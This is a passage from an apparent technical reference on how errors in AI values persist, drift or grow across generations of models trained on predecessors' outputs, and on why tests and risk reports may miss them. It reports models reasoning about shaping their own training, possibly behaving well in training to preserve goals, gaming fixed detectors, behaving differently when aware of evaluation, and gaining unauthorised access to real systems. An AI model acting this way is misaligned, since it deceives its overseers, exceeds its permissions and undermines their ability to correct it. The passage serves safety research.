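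The eigenvalue formula does not explain the trouble with faces, because it gives about 0.5 at λ = 1. Real training uses limited data and finds imperfect solutions, so each handover adds new errors as well as passing on old ones. The results were also uneven, since at every λ EDM's images became less faithful to the real ones over successive rounds but covered more of their variety.

### Missing supervision alone causes drift

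Removing outside data from a direction raises λ / (r + λ) towards 1 but never above it. As the ratio nears 1, the error stays about the same size from one generation to the next. Plain imitation therefore could not produce the eigenvalue of 1.2 in the earlier examples, however much of the data came from models.

Zenil and colleagues make the same point about a model that learns only from its predecessor. Its training loss is lowest when it reproduces the predecessor's distribution exactly, so perfect imitation changes nothing. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that in practice, too, the behaviour developers choose for present models may carry over to later ones by default. That is a reason to expect the behaviour to persist, not to grow. OpenAI writes its specification of model behaviour for only the next zero to three months, but the effects could last much longer.

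Persistent errors still cause trouble because new ones keep adding to them. Suppose chance adds an error of typical size 0.01 at each handover. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, the accumulated error stays around 0.012. With an eigenvalue of 1, old errors never shrink, and the total typically reaches 0.055 after 30 generations and 0.1 after 100. The typical size of this accumulated error, called drift, grows with the square root of the number of generations, much more slowly than error in an expanding direction.

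Bertrand and colleagues worked out a simple case in which each generation fits a bell curve to random samples from the previous curve, with no real data. The curve's centre takes a random step each time, and nothing pulls it back. Its width also shrinks on average, because a limited sample tends to understate it slightly. With 100 samples per generation, the width is expected to shrink by about 0.25% at each step, leaving 8% of the original after 1,000 generations.

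The share of outside data may also change during the chain. Zenil and colleagues show that the initial error still dies out if this share falls towards zero slowly enough. If the shares at successive handovers are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t handovers is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, which tends to zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error approaches half its original size. Every handover in this second chain shrinks the error, so eigenvalues below 1 don't guarantee that the error dies out when the map keeps changing.

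### Expansion also needs amplification

Developers usually train a successor on only some of its predecessor's answers, often those scored highest by a judge, which may itself be a model. If this selection exaggerates the predecessor's error, the successor learns from examples more extreme than the predecessor's average answer.

A toy model, original to this reference, shows when this produces an expanding direction. In a single direction, training chooses the successor's error x to minimise

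a·x² + λb·(x − g·previous)².

Here a is the curvature from outside data, b is the curvature from model-made data, and "previous" is the predecessor's error. The selection gain, g, is the factor by which selection exaggerates that error. Setting the derivative to zero gives a·x + λb·(x − g·previous) = 0. With r = a/b, this becomes

x = λg / (r + λ) × previous.

The eigenvalue is λg / (r + λ), which exceeds 1 when

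r < λ(g − 1).

With equal amounts of data (λ = 1), the eigenvalues are:

| | Plain imitation (g = 1) | Selection gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Well supervised (r = 4) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Poorly supervised (r = 0.05) | 0.95 | 1.14 |

The error grows only when poor supervision is combined with amplification. The same recipe and gain multiply the error by 0.24 at each handover in one direction and by 1.14 in another, so the intended values are a saddle point. In the well-supervised direction, less than 2% of the error remains after three handovers. In the other, the error doubles about every five handovers, growing from 0.01 to about 1 after 35.

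Strong supervision can keep errors from growing even when amplification is large. At r = 4 and λ = 1, the gain would have to exceed 5 before errors grew. A modest gain is more dangerous when training relies heavily on model-made data. At λ = 10 and g = 1.2, a direction with r = 1 has an eigenvalue of 1.09, so errors grow along it even though each outside example constrains it as firmly as each model-made example does.

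The gain can also be below 1. If Christiano's corrigible agent removed a tenth of its own error from the training data it wrote, g would be 0.9, and errors would shrink even in a direction with no outside supervision, which imitation cannot achieve.

### A constant push moves the resting place

Some influences add the same error at every handover, however large the current error is. Human raters might always slightly prefer flattering answers, for instance. If the push is p per generation, then

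next error = eigenvalue × present error + p.

When the eigenvalue is below 1, the error settles at p / (1 − eigenvalue), where the next error equals the present one. This is displacement, because the chain is stable but settles at a nonzero error. With p = 0.01, the error settles at 0.013 if the eigenvalue is 0.24 and at 0.2 if it is 0.95. If the eigenvalue is 1, the error keeps growing by 0.01 per generation.

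The next table starts from a perfect first model and applies a push of 0.01 at each handover.

| Eigenvalue | Error after 10 generations | After 30 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 1.14 | 0.20 | 3.8 | beyond the linear rule |

After ten generations, the chains with eigenvalues of 0.95 and 1 would be hard to tell apart, although the first is approaching a limit and the second will keep moving for as long as the push continues. In the chain with an eigenvalue of 1.14, the push has shifted the saddle point to −0.07, so even a perfect first model starts to one side of it. The chain's error reaches 1 after 21 generations.

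When the eigenvalue is below 1, halving the push halves the final error. In the expanding direction, the error still grows, and halving the push only delays that growth by about five generations.

Bertrand and colleagues apply similar reasoning to imperfect training in their Theorem 2. If each handover adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most ρ, the added errors contribute at most e / (1 − ρ) to the total. This is 2e when ρ is 0.5 and 20e when it is 0.95. A longer chain has more chances of an unlucky sample, so the sampling part of e in their bound rises with the chain's length, though very slowly.

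Mistakes in the outside data also cause displacement. If the data are off by d, plain imitation eventually brings the chain to an error of d in every direction the data supervise. Adding more of the same data only makes it get there sooner. Wei Dai worries that overseers may misunderstand their own values, which would be a problem of this kind, and the eigenvalues would not reveal it.

### Attributes that an objective leaves out

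The best-known theoretical result on neglected values, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), predates this work on retraining. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still take resources from that attribute and use them for one in its objective.

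The example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of their values, and the squares of those values can add up to at most 100. An equal split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the best it can do is about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.

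Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the harm can be arbitrarily large. At least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough, and large changes to the world in any direction must eventually become either impossible or undesirable. This typically happens when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more to achieve than the one before. The result holds regardless of how the robot optimises its objective.

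The theory describes one robot changing the world, so it applies to a chain of models passing on values only by analogy. A neglected attribute resembles a direction with no outside supervision, where r is zero and the eigenvalue under plain imitation is 1. The robot's reason for taking resources from that attribute acts as a push on the error, which grows steadily until it reaches a limit.

Expansion requires the push to strengthen as the loss grows, but in the recommendation example it weakens. Lowering diversity from 5 to 4 frees 9 units of the shared resource (25 − 16), while lowering it from 1 to 0 frees only 1. The theory therefore supports displacement, possibly severe, or steady growth of the loss where nothing limits it. It could support expansion if each generation also chose the next one's objective and left out more of whatever it already neglected, but the paper describes no such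 mechanism.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on updating the objective fits this reading. The person repeatedly chooses which attributes the robot should improve, picking those that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource. In the example, these are the scarcest ones. Each small step then makes the person better off, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The updates pull neglected attributes back up, which a fixed objective cannot do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimises a faulty objective. Such limits would weaken the push but would not reverse it.

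### Which judges amplify an error

Optimisation can turn a small mistake in an objective into a large mistake in behaviour. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If its designers mistakenly give a reward of M/20, just 5% of the real reward, for staying in an intermediate state on the way, the agent earns more on average by staying there forever and no longer pursues the goal.

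This happens within one round of training. For errors to grow along a chain of models, the faulty behaviour would also have to make the next objective worse. A model that judges its successor's training data could cause that, but sharing the model's bias is not enough.

We can extend the toy model to show why. Suppose a model's answers follow a bell curve centered on its own error, x, with a standard deviation of 1. A judge then makes some answers more likely to enter the training data.

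| What the judge favours | Average error of the selected answers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers closest to the model's own average | x | None (g = 1) |
| Answers further in the direction of the model's error, in proportion to that error | 1.2x | Amplification (g = 1.2) |
| Answers further in one fixed direction, whatever the model's error | x + 0.01 | A push |
| Answers closest to the intended values | 0.8x | Correction (g = 0.8) |

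The figures depend on how strongly the judge prefers some answers to others. For a bell curve of this width, multiplying each answer's chance of being chosen by e^(sy), where y is the answer's error, moves the average error by exactly s. Setting s to 0.2x gives a gain of 1.2, and setting it to 0.01 gives the push in the table.

A judge that is a copy of the model may prefer answers like its own typical ones, which makes the training data less varied but leaves their average unchanged. Amplification occurs when the judge treats more of a trait as better and this preference grows along with the error. For example, a slightly flattering model might give the highest score to the most flattering answer, and its more flattering successor might reward flattery even more strongly. If developers kept the original judge for the whole chain, its preference would instead push each generation toward flattery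 by the same amount.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because errors spread when the systems share the same blind spots. In the toy model, an error persists with an eigenvalue near 1 if the judge shares the blind spot and cannot detect it, but can grow if the judge shares the taste for it and scores the error favorably.

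Catalini and colleagues describe alignment as ongoing maintenance that fails if human oversight stays fixed while AI systems do more than people can check. Their argument uses an economic model and gives no values for r or g. Some experiments on chains of models have measured selection effects, but a gain measured for one trait and one judge may not apply to other traits or judges.

### Models that reason about their own training

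A model that considers how training will change it may be another source of amplification. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found examples while reviewing routine behavioural tests for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. Sometimes it decided how to act partly by considering what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

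In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve misaligned goals. A model might behave well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goals afterwards.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about what earns reward during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI observed such reasoning in one of its models by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. A model that reasons this way may correctly recognise that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

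Anthropic tests its models for related behaviour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a "goal-guarding evaluation", which tests whether a model protects its goals from training. The review also has a topic headed "Friendly Gradient Hacker". A gradient hacker is a model that deliberately steers its own training.

The GLM-5.3 examples are occasional observations of one model and do not measure a gain. Protecting a goal from training differs from amplifying it. If a model's behaviour in training hides an error, outside feedback has less effect on that error, which lowers r. On its own, this moves the eigenvalue towards 1, so the error lasts longer but does not grow. For g to exceed 1, the model would also have to write or choose training data that exaggerate the error. GLM-5.3's worry about reinforcing a misaligned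 action could even have the opposite effect if it led the model to avoid such actions and kept them out of the data.

Protection could still turn a contracting direction into an expanding one if something else supplied the gain. With λ = 1 and a judge with a gain of 1.2, a direction with r = 0.4 has an eigenvalue of 0.86, so errors shrink. If the model hid its error well enough to reduce r to 0.1, the eigenvalue would rise to 1.09 and the error would grow, even with the same judge and the same amount of outside data.

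## Why average results can look stable while a few directions diverge

A judge that favors some trait, or a model that hides an error, may raise the eigenvalue above 1 in only a few directions. Developers rarely measure each direction separately. They look at overall scores and pass rates, which can keep improving while the errors in those few directions grow.

### A thousand directions, ten of them expanding

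Suppose a value space has 1,000 eigendirections. At each handover, errors halve along 990 of them (eigenvalue 0.5) and grow by 30% along the other ten (eigenvalue 1.3). Suppose also that the Jacobian is symmetric, meaning that for any two value numbers, each affects the other equally strongly. Its eigendirections are then at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the square of the total error is the sum of the squares of the errors along each direction.

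The first model has a total error of 1, spread evenly over all the directions, so each part has a square of 1/1,000. A handover multiplies this square by 0.5² = 0.25 in a contracting direction and by 1.3² = 1.69 in an expanding one. After t handovers, the 1,000 parts combine to give

total error = √(0.99 × 0.25^t + 0.01 × 1.69^t).

The next table gives each error relative to its starting size.

| Generation | Total error | Average over directions | Median direction | Share of squared error in the ten expanding directions |
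|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 99% |
| 9 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 0.002 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.001 | over 99.9% |

The total error falls for three generations and is back above its starting size by generation 9. The average error over directions falls until generation 6 and does not exceed its starting value until generation 18. The median error never rises, because 99% of directions improve at every handover.

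A developer is unlikely to know the total error, which includes dimensions that nobody measures. Suppose the developer has a perfect test for each of the 990 contracting directions and none for the other ten. By generation 10, the measured errors would have shrunk a thousandfold, while the unmeasured errors would have grown to almost 14 times their original size.

Averaging the eigenvalues also obscures the expanding directions. Their mean is 0.508, compared with 0.500 if all 1,000 directions contracted. The ten expanding directions would need an eigenvalue above 50 to bring the mean above 1.

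The geometric mean, about 0.505, measures the change in volume. For a cloud of first models with slightly different values, each handover multiplies the volume by 0.505 to the power of 1,000, or about 10⁻²⁹⁷. The volume almost vanishes, but the cloud still gets 30% longer in ten directions each time. The spectral radius is 1.3, and it would be the same if only one direction expanded.

### Random changes almost never show growth

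A developer can test a handover by running it twice, once from the current model and once from a copy with its values changed slightly in a random direction. The developer then divides the difference between the two successors by the size of the original change. A result above 1 means the change grew.

In the example, the result depends on p, the share of the change's squared length that lies in the expanding directions:

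result = √(0.25 + 1.44p).

On average, a random change has 1% of its squared length in the directions that grow, so its total length shrinks to about 0.51 times the original. The total length grows only if that share is above 52%. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, the share is almost always below 3%, so nearly every test gives a result between 0.50 and 0.54. The chance that any one test shows growth is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so even a million tests would almost certainly show none.

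Very precise measurements might show an average slightly above 0.50. But the developer has no reason to expect exactly 0.50, since the contracting eigenvalues in a real system would differ from one another. A few eigenvalues of 0.6 would raise a single-generation average about as much as a smaller number of eigenvalues of 1.3.

The growth would become visible if the developer followed the same change through several more handovers, because the contracting parts would shrink toward zero. Methods that find expanding directions rely on this kind of repetition.

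### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a developer could test individual eigendirections without noise and chose 300 at random. If 1% of all directions expanded, the chance that all 300 tested directions contracted would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even if all 300 contracted, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 1% of all directions expand.

If n tests find no expanding directions, about 3/n of all directions could still be expanding. In a space with 100,000 directions, 300 such tests would be consistent with about 1,000 expanding ones. Expansion is slightly easier to detect in a smaller space. If ten of only 1,000 directions expand and the developer never tests the same one twice, the chance that 300 tests miss all ten falls to about 3%. But if only one of the 1,000 expanded, the developer would have to test 950 of them for a 95% chance of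 finding it.

These figures are optimistic because a developer would not normally know the eigendirections in advance, and real tests are noisy. If a test detected growth only half the time, 300 clean results would still be consistent with growth in about 2% of directions. An eigenvalue of 1.05 would be especially easy to miss, because one handover increases the error by only 5%.

### Tests cluster where supervision is already strong

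Developers write tests for failures they have thought of, and they usually collect training data for the same failures. Under the toy recipe for selected data, errors grow where outside data are weak, so the directions most likely to expand are also among the least likely to have a test.

Clustering can make a clean record very weak evidence that no direction expands. Suppose 1% of directions expand, but each test is only a twentieth as likely to land on one as a random test would be. There is then an 86% chance that all 300 tests come back clean. A clean record is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if no direction expands as if 1% do, compared with about 20 times for random tests.

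Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working without human direction, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten known kinds of alignment failure. One was the violation of privacy, which three benchmarks measured. Taking one failure at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and found a fix for each that did not reduce the models' capabilities. This is good evidence that AI can help correct a known error once somebody has built a way to measure it, but much weaker evidence that it can help with failures for which no benchmark exists.

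A large sample can miss cases that fall outside its selection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts in August 2026, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI models.

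Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Targeting was still much better than chance. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of 141,000 from the larger collection would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of the four. A developer who knows what to look for should therefore not switch to random tests. However, the size of a targeted search provides little evidence about what lies outside the target.

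### Metrics that weaken when developers select on them

So far we have assumed that the tests stay equally accurate throughout the chain. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal considered what happens if training gradually makes the tests less accurate. Their "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" is that an initially aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed, unreliable metrics.

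When modifications make a system misaligned, developers correct only the misalignment that their metrics detect. Corrected systems may drift again, possibly in ways the metrics miss, so undetected misalignment becomes more common. Clymer and colleagues compare this to training a language model against a fixed reward model, which scores its answers. After enough training, the language model exploits flaws in the reward model, getting high scores by using words such as "wedding" and "family". Researchers therefore limit the amount of training.

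Their simplest model of training has one number for how aligned the system is and another for the detector's bias, meaning how much the detector overstates alignment. The detector reports the sum of the two plus some noise, capped at 1. Training rewards high reports, while occasional nudges lower alignment.

A version without noise shows why correction gradually fails. The detector's report depends only on the sum of alignment and bias, so training can raise it by increasing either one, and small training steps increase both equally. Suppose alignment starts at 1, bias starts at 0, and a nudge lowers alignment by 0.1. Correction brings the report back to 1 but leaves alignment at 0.95 and bias at 0.05. If this repeats, alignment falls to 0.5 after ten rounds and to zero after 20, although the detector reports perfect alignment at the end of every round.

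Noise adds to the problem. The report cannot exceed 1, so a random upward error is cut off while a downward one counts in full, which lowers the average score. Training can compensate by increasing the bias. In simulations by Clymer and colleagues, noise alone made the detector exaggerate.

This model produces steady drift, not expansion. The detector corrects errors in the sum of alignment and bias but not in their difference, so the eigenvalue for the difference is 1. The model would have a saddle point only if greater misalignment also produced larger nudges or made the detector lose accuracy faster.

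Clymer and colleagues also found a condition under which the drift stops. A detector might depend on internal features that the model needs for other work, such as writing code. Weakening the detector would then make the model less capable, so training would counteract the change. When they added a small penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. A metric can therefore remain useful for longer if fooling it makes the model less capable, although nobody knows how large this effect is in real models.

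Another of their simulations followed 10,000 AI agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easy their misalignment was to detect. Selection removed the fastest drifters first, so the remaining agents drifted more and more slowly. The aligned share fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps, so it fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. If agents that barely drifted were rare at the start, much more misalignment accumulated before the rate levelled off.

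Clymer and colleagues themselves point out a gap in the hypothesis. They argue that systems drift away from alignment because alignment is a very specific state. But misalignment that stays hidden from every detector is also very specific, so the same reasoning implies that systems would drift away from it too. The argument works only if there are many more hidden misaligned states than aligned ones, which nobody has tested. A reader of an earlier version of their paper added that damage to a model's later training would probably return the model to its behaviour before that training. The result might be incoherent and bad, but it would not amount to a new set of goals.

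Clymer and colleagues' own experiment was inconclusive. They kept training models without selecting for alignment, and tested them with emails that let them either obey the law or protect themselves. In one, a government was considering a compulsory off-switch for AI, and the model could give honest technical advice or exaggerate the dangers to frighten legislators. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis does not predict. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either wrong or unproblematic, partly because developers may find better metrics faster than the old ones fail.

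### How long the growth takes

Even in a direction that really expands, an error may take a long time to matter. The next table shows how an error grows from 0.001, assuming that developers can detect it once it reaches 0.1.

| Eigenvalue | Generation when the error reaches 0.1 | Generation when it reaches 1 | Time to reach 1 at four generations a year | Time to reach 1 at one generation a week |
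|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95 | 142 | 35 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.3 | 18 | 27 | 7 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 2.5 years | 10 weeks |

About two-thirds of the growth happens before anyone can detect it. Once they detect it, developers would have nine generations to respond at an eigenvalue of 1.3 and three at an eigenvalue of 2. Tests that could detect an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 would roughly double this time at any eigenvalue.

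The last two columns differ only in how often handovers happen, which depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined this speedup with access to a private version of Anthropic's report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk. Neither finding is an estimate of generations per year, but a developer planning for decades of slow growth would need to be confident that handovers won't become much more frequent.

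### When a saddle may not matter

A short chain can end before errors in an expanding direction grow large enough to matter. Five handovers at an eigenvalue of 1.3 turn an error of 0.001 into about 0.004, as do thirty handovers at 1.05. A developer who plans to stop at that point, or to start again from a model that people have checked independently, may not need to prove that every direction contracts.

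Frequent changes to the training method can also limit the error. If a direction has an eigenvalue of 1.3 under one method and 0.7 under the next, the two handovers together multiply the error by 0.91, so it shrinks overall even though the first handover increases it. This depends on luck or deliberate correction, and changing methods could just as easily make the error grow.

Some expanding directions may be harmless. If each model in a chain liked owls more than the last, total error would become large, but no one would be in danger. In the main example, if all ten expanding directions were harmless like this, the rise in total error from 0.25 to 1.38 would matter less than the fall before it. Total error is a poor measure of harm because it weights every direction equally.

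The judgement has to cover the whole eigendirection, however. Suppose an expanding direction combines a taste for long sentences with a reluctance to accept correction, in a ratio of ten to one. Both grow at the same rate, so when the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.1. A developer who looked only at the sentences would have dismissed the error as a matter of style.

Growth may also level off once the error is too large for the linear rule to hold. For example, suppose an error of e becomes 1.3e − 30e³ at the next handover. A tiny error grows by about 30% per handover, but at 0.1 the cubic term cancels the growth and the error stays there. The intended values are still a saddle point if other directions contract, yet the chain settles only 0.1 away from them. A developer cannot calculate this distance from the eigenvalue alone, and whether it is acceptable depends on what an error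 of 0.1 means in practice.

These possibilities weaken the claim that every saddle leads to disaster. But establishing any of them requires evidence about the particular direction, such as its eigenvalue or its effect on behaviour, which a developer with only average scores does not have.

### What current safety assessments establish

Companies assess their current models, and the case for a long chain would have to build on those assessments. One of the most detailed is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers February to July 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

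Anthropic thinks severe misalignment across most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and one of its four reasons is its experience with earlier models. In the 1,000-direction example, reasoning from earlier models would look strongest at generation 3, after three improvements in a row and just before the total error starts to rise. Anthropic used this reasoning to assess particular models and did not claim that it holds for an indefinite chain of generations.

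The company separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. This kind of misalignment is closer to an error in a few directions. The company lists as limitations that it may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Such a sudden change would mean that the transmission map had changed too.

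In March, the outside reviewer METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its main disagreement was about how much the alignment assessment could detect. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that there was more of the same kind.

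Anthropic did not discover the January incident, which involved an early version of that model, until five months after this review. The incident happened during an evaluation, so it does not contradict METR's observation about public use, but it shows that a period without known incidents can still include an undiscovered one.

Test results are also less informative if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it took a situation for a test and let this affect a substantive choice. They found fairly strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the report gives little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour,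 or in which direction. If models behave better when they recognise a test, scores could rise from one generation to the next because models recognise tests more often, even if their values stay the same.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

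METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

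For a chain of AI generations, METR's reasons matter more than its conclusion. Limited capability can make a misaligned model safe today, but developers build each generation to be more capable than the last, so that protection would weaken even if the models' values stayed the same. Evidence that the values were sound might carry over to later generations, but METR found that evidence inadequate.

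METR assessed the risk from particular models, while Clymer and colleagues studied simplified systems and ran one small experiment. Neither estimated a Jacobian. Their work gives reasons to distrust clean test results, but it does not show that any direction expands in a real chain.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has taught the models to game them. She wants companies and independent investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge for themselves. For a chain of models, useful evidence would include scores on the same tests for several successive generations, reported separately for each behaviour. A single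 average would hide the few behaviours that were getting worse, and acceptance scores for those same behaviours may keep rising while correctness falls.

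## Looking for the expanding directions

Average scores and random one-step tests can easily miss a few growing errors. Developers can look for them more directly by putting a known error into a model, running the handover and measuring the errors in the next generation. Each experiment requires training at least one new generation, so developers may also want to use records of past models or start with the directions they already suspect of expanding.

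### Paired lineages

A paired lineage starts with two copies of one model. The developer adds a small known error to one copy, for instance by briefly training it to be slightly more flattering. Each copy then produces a successor using the same recipe, the same outside data and, as far as possible, the same random choices. The difference between the successors, divided by the size of the added error, shows how the handover changes an error of that kind.

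Any influence that affects both lineages equally, such as a constant push of 0.01 towards flattery, cancels out when one successor's values are subtracted from the other's. When errors are small, the original model's own error also cancels out, so the developer does not need to know the intended values exactly.

If the Jacobian has 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.35 off it, and the developer adds 0.1 to the first value number, the successors of the altered and unaltered copies differ by (0.085, 0.035). Dividing by 0.1 gives (0.85, 0.35), the first column of the Jacobian. Changing the second number instead gives the other column. For 1,000 value numbers, the developer would need 1,001 training runs, one for each of the 1,000 altered copies and one for the unaltered copy.

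Noise increases the number of successors needed. Suppose chance variation in training and measurement has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each successor. The difference between two successors then has a standard deviation of about 0.014. Dividing by an added error of 0.1 gives the estimated factor a standard deviation of 0.14, which is too imprecise to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05. Averaging 32 pairs would reduce it to 0.025.

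A larger added error would be easier to distinguish from the noise, but the linear rule might no longer hold. In the earlier example where an error of e becomes 1.3e − 30e³, an added error of 0.1 is still 0.1 after the handover, so the growth factor appears to be 1. An added error of 0.03 gives a growth factor of 1.27, closer to the true value of 1.3.

The developer should also measure the added error instead of assuming its size. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one rejecting it. They then trained small Llama and Qwen models to prefer one side. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to prefer the supporting side, support on immigration shifted by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 under DPO, a common training method. Under two other methods, SimPO and PPO, it shifted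 by 0.15 and zero, respectively.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a related design in which the lineages differed in their training data instead of their starting values. Each model in one lineage learned only from text written by its predecessor, while those in the other learned from the same amount of fresh real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. After five generations of Pythia-160M, a small model, the first lineage's perplexity was 2.13 times that of the second.

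The comparison lineage's perplexity also rose, from 23.2 to about 30, before levelling off. Without that comparison, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of model-written text. Gupte and colleagues trained each lineage only once because of the cost, even though their largest model had only about 2 billion parameters, so their results do not show how far two identical lineages would diverge by chance.

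### Following the direction of the difference

Developers can avoid measuring the whole Jacobian by running one pair of lineages for several generations. In the example with 990 eigenvalues of 0.5 and ten of 1.3, a difference spread evenly over all directions shrinks for three handovers, but the ten expanding directions make up a growing share of it. After five handovers, they account for 99% of its squared length.

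This is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue. Multiplying a vector by the same matrix repeatedly makes the part with the largest eigenvalue grow relative to the rest. Each handover multiplies the ratio of the expanding part to the contracting part by 2.6 (1.3 / 0.5). After five handovers, for which the developer has trained ten models instead of 1,001, the difference points almost entirely along the expanding directions and grows by close to 30% each time.

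The number of dimensions has little effect on how many handovers are needed. If only one direction in 1,000 expanded, it would account for most of the squared difference after four handovers, and one in a million would do so after eight. The gap between the eigenvalues matters much more. With ten eigenvalues of 1.05 and 990 of 0.95, the expanding part would need 23 handovers to become the larger one.

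A developer could also look for expansion without adding any error on purpose, by training every generation twice and letting chance differences between the two lineages supply the starting change. Suppose the lineages begin with identical models, and each handover adds a fresh random difference of the same typical size, spread evenly over all 1,000 directions. In the main example, the expanding directions would account for most of the squared difference after about nine handovers.

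However, a single run does not find every expanding direction. If ten directions share the eigenvalue 1.3, the difference settles on one mixture of them, and the developer needs at least ten different starting changes to map them all. A fast-growing harmless error can also hide a slower-growing dangerous one. If a liking for owls grows by 50% per handover and a reluctance to accept correction grows by 20%, the ratio of the first to the second grows about ninefold over ten handovers. The developer would have to subtract the owl part and continue with what is left.

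The developer also sees only the value numbers that the tests measure. An expanding direction will eventually show up in the tests if it includes any of these numbers, but not if it consists entirely of unmeasured ones.

Arnoldi iteration refines the method by using the differences from every step instead of only the last. It makes them perpendicular to one another, so that they don't all end up pointing in almost the same direction, and computes how the Jacobian acts on the space they span. This gives a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate some of the Jacobian's, usually the outermost ones first.

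In the 1,000-direction example, two handovers are enough. Call the starting change d₀ and the next two differences d₁ and d₂. Because the only eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.3, these differences always satisfy

d₂ = 1.8 d₁ − 0.65 d₀.

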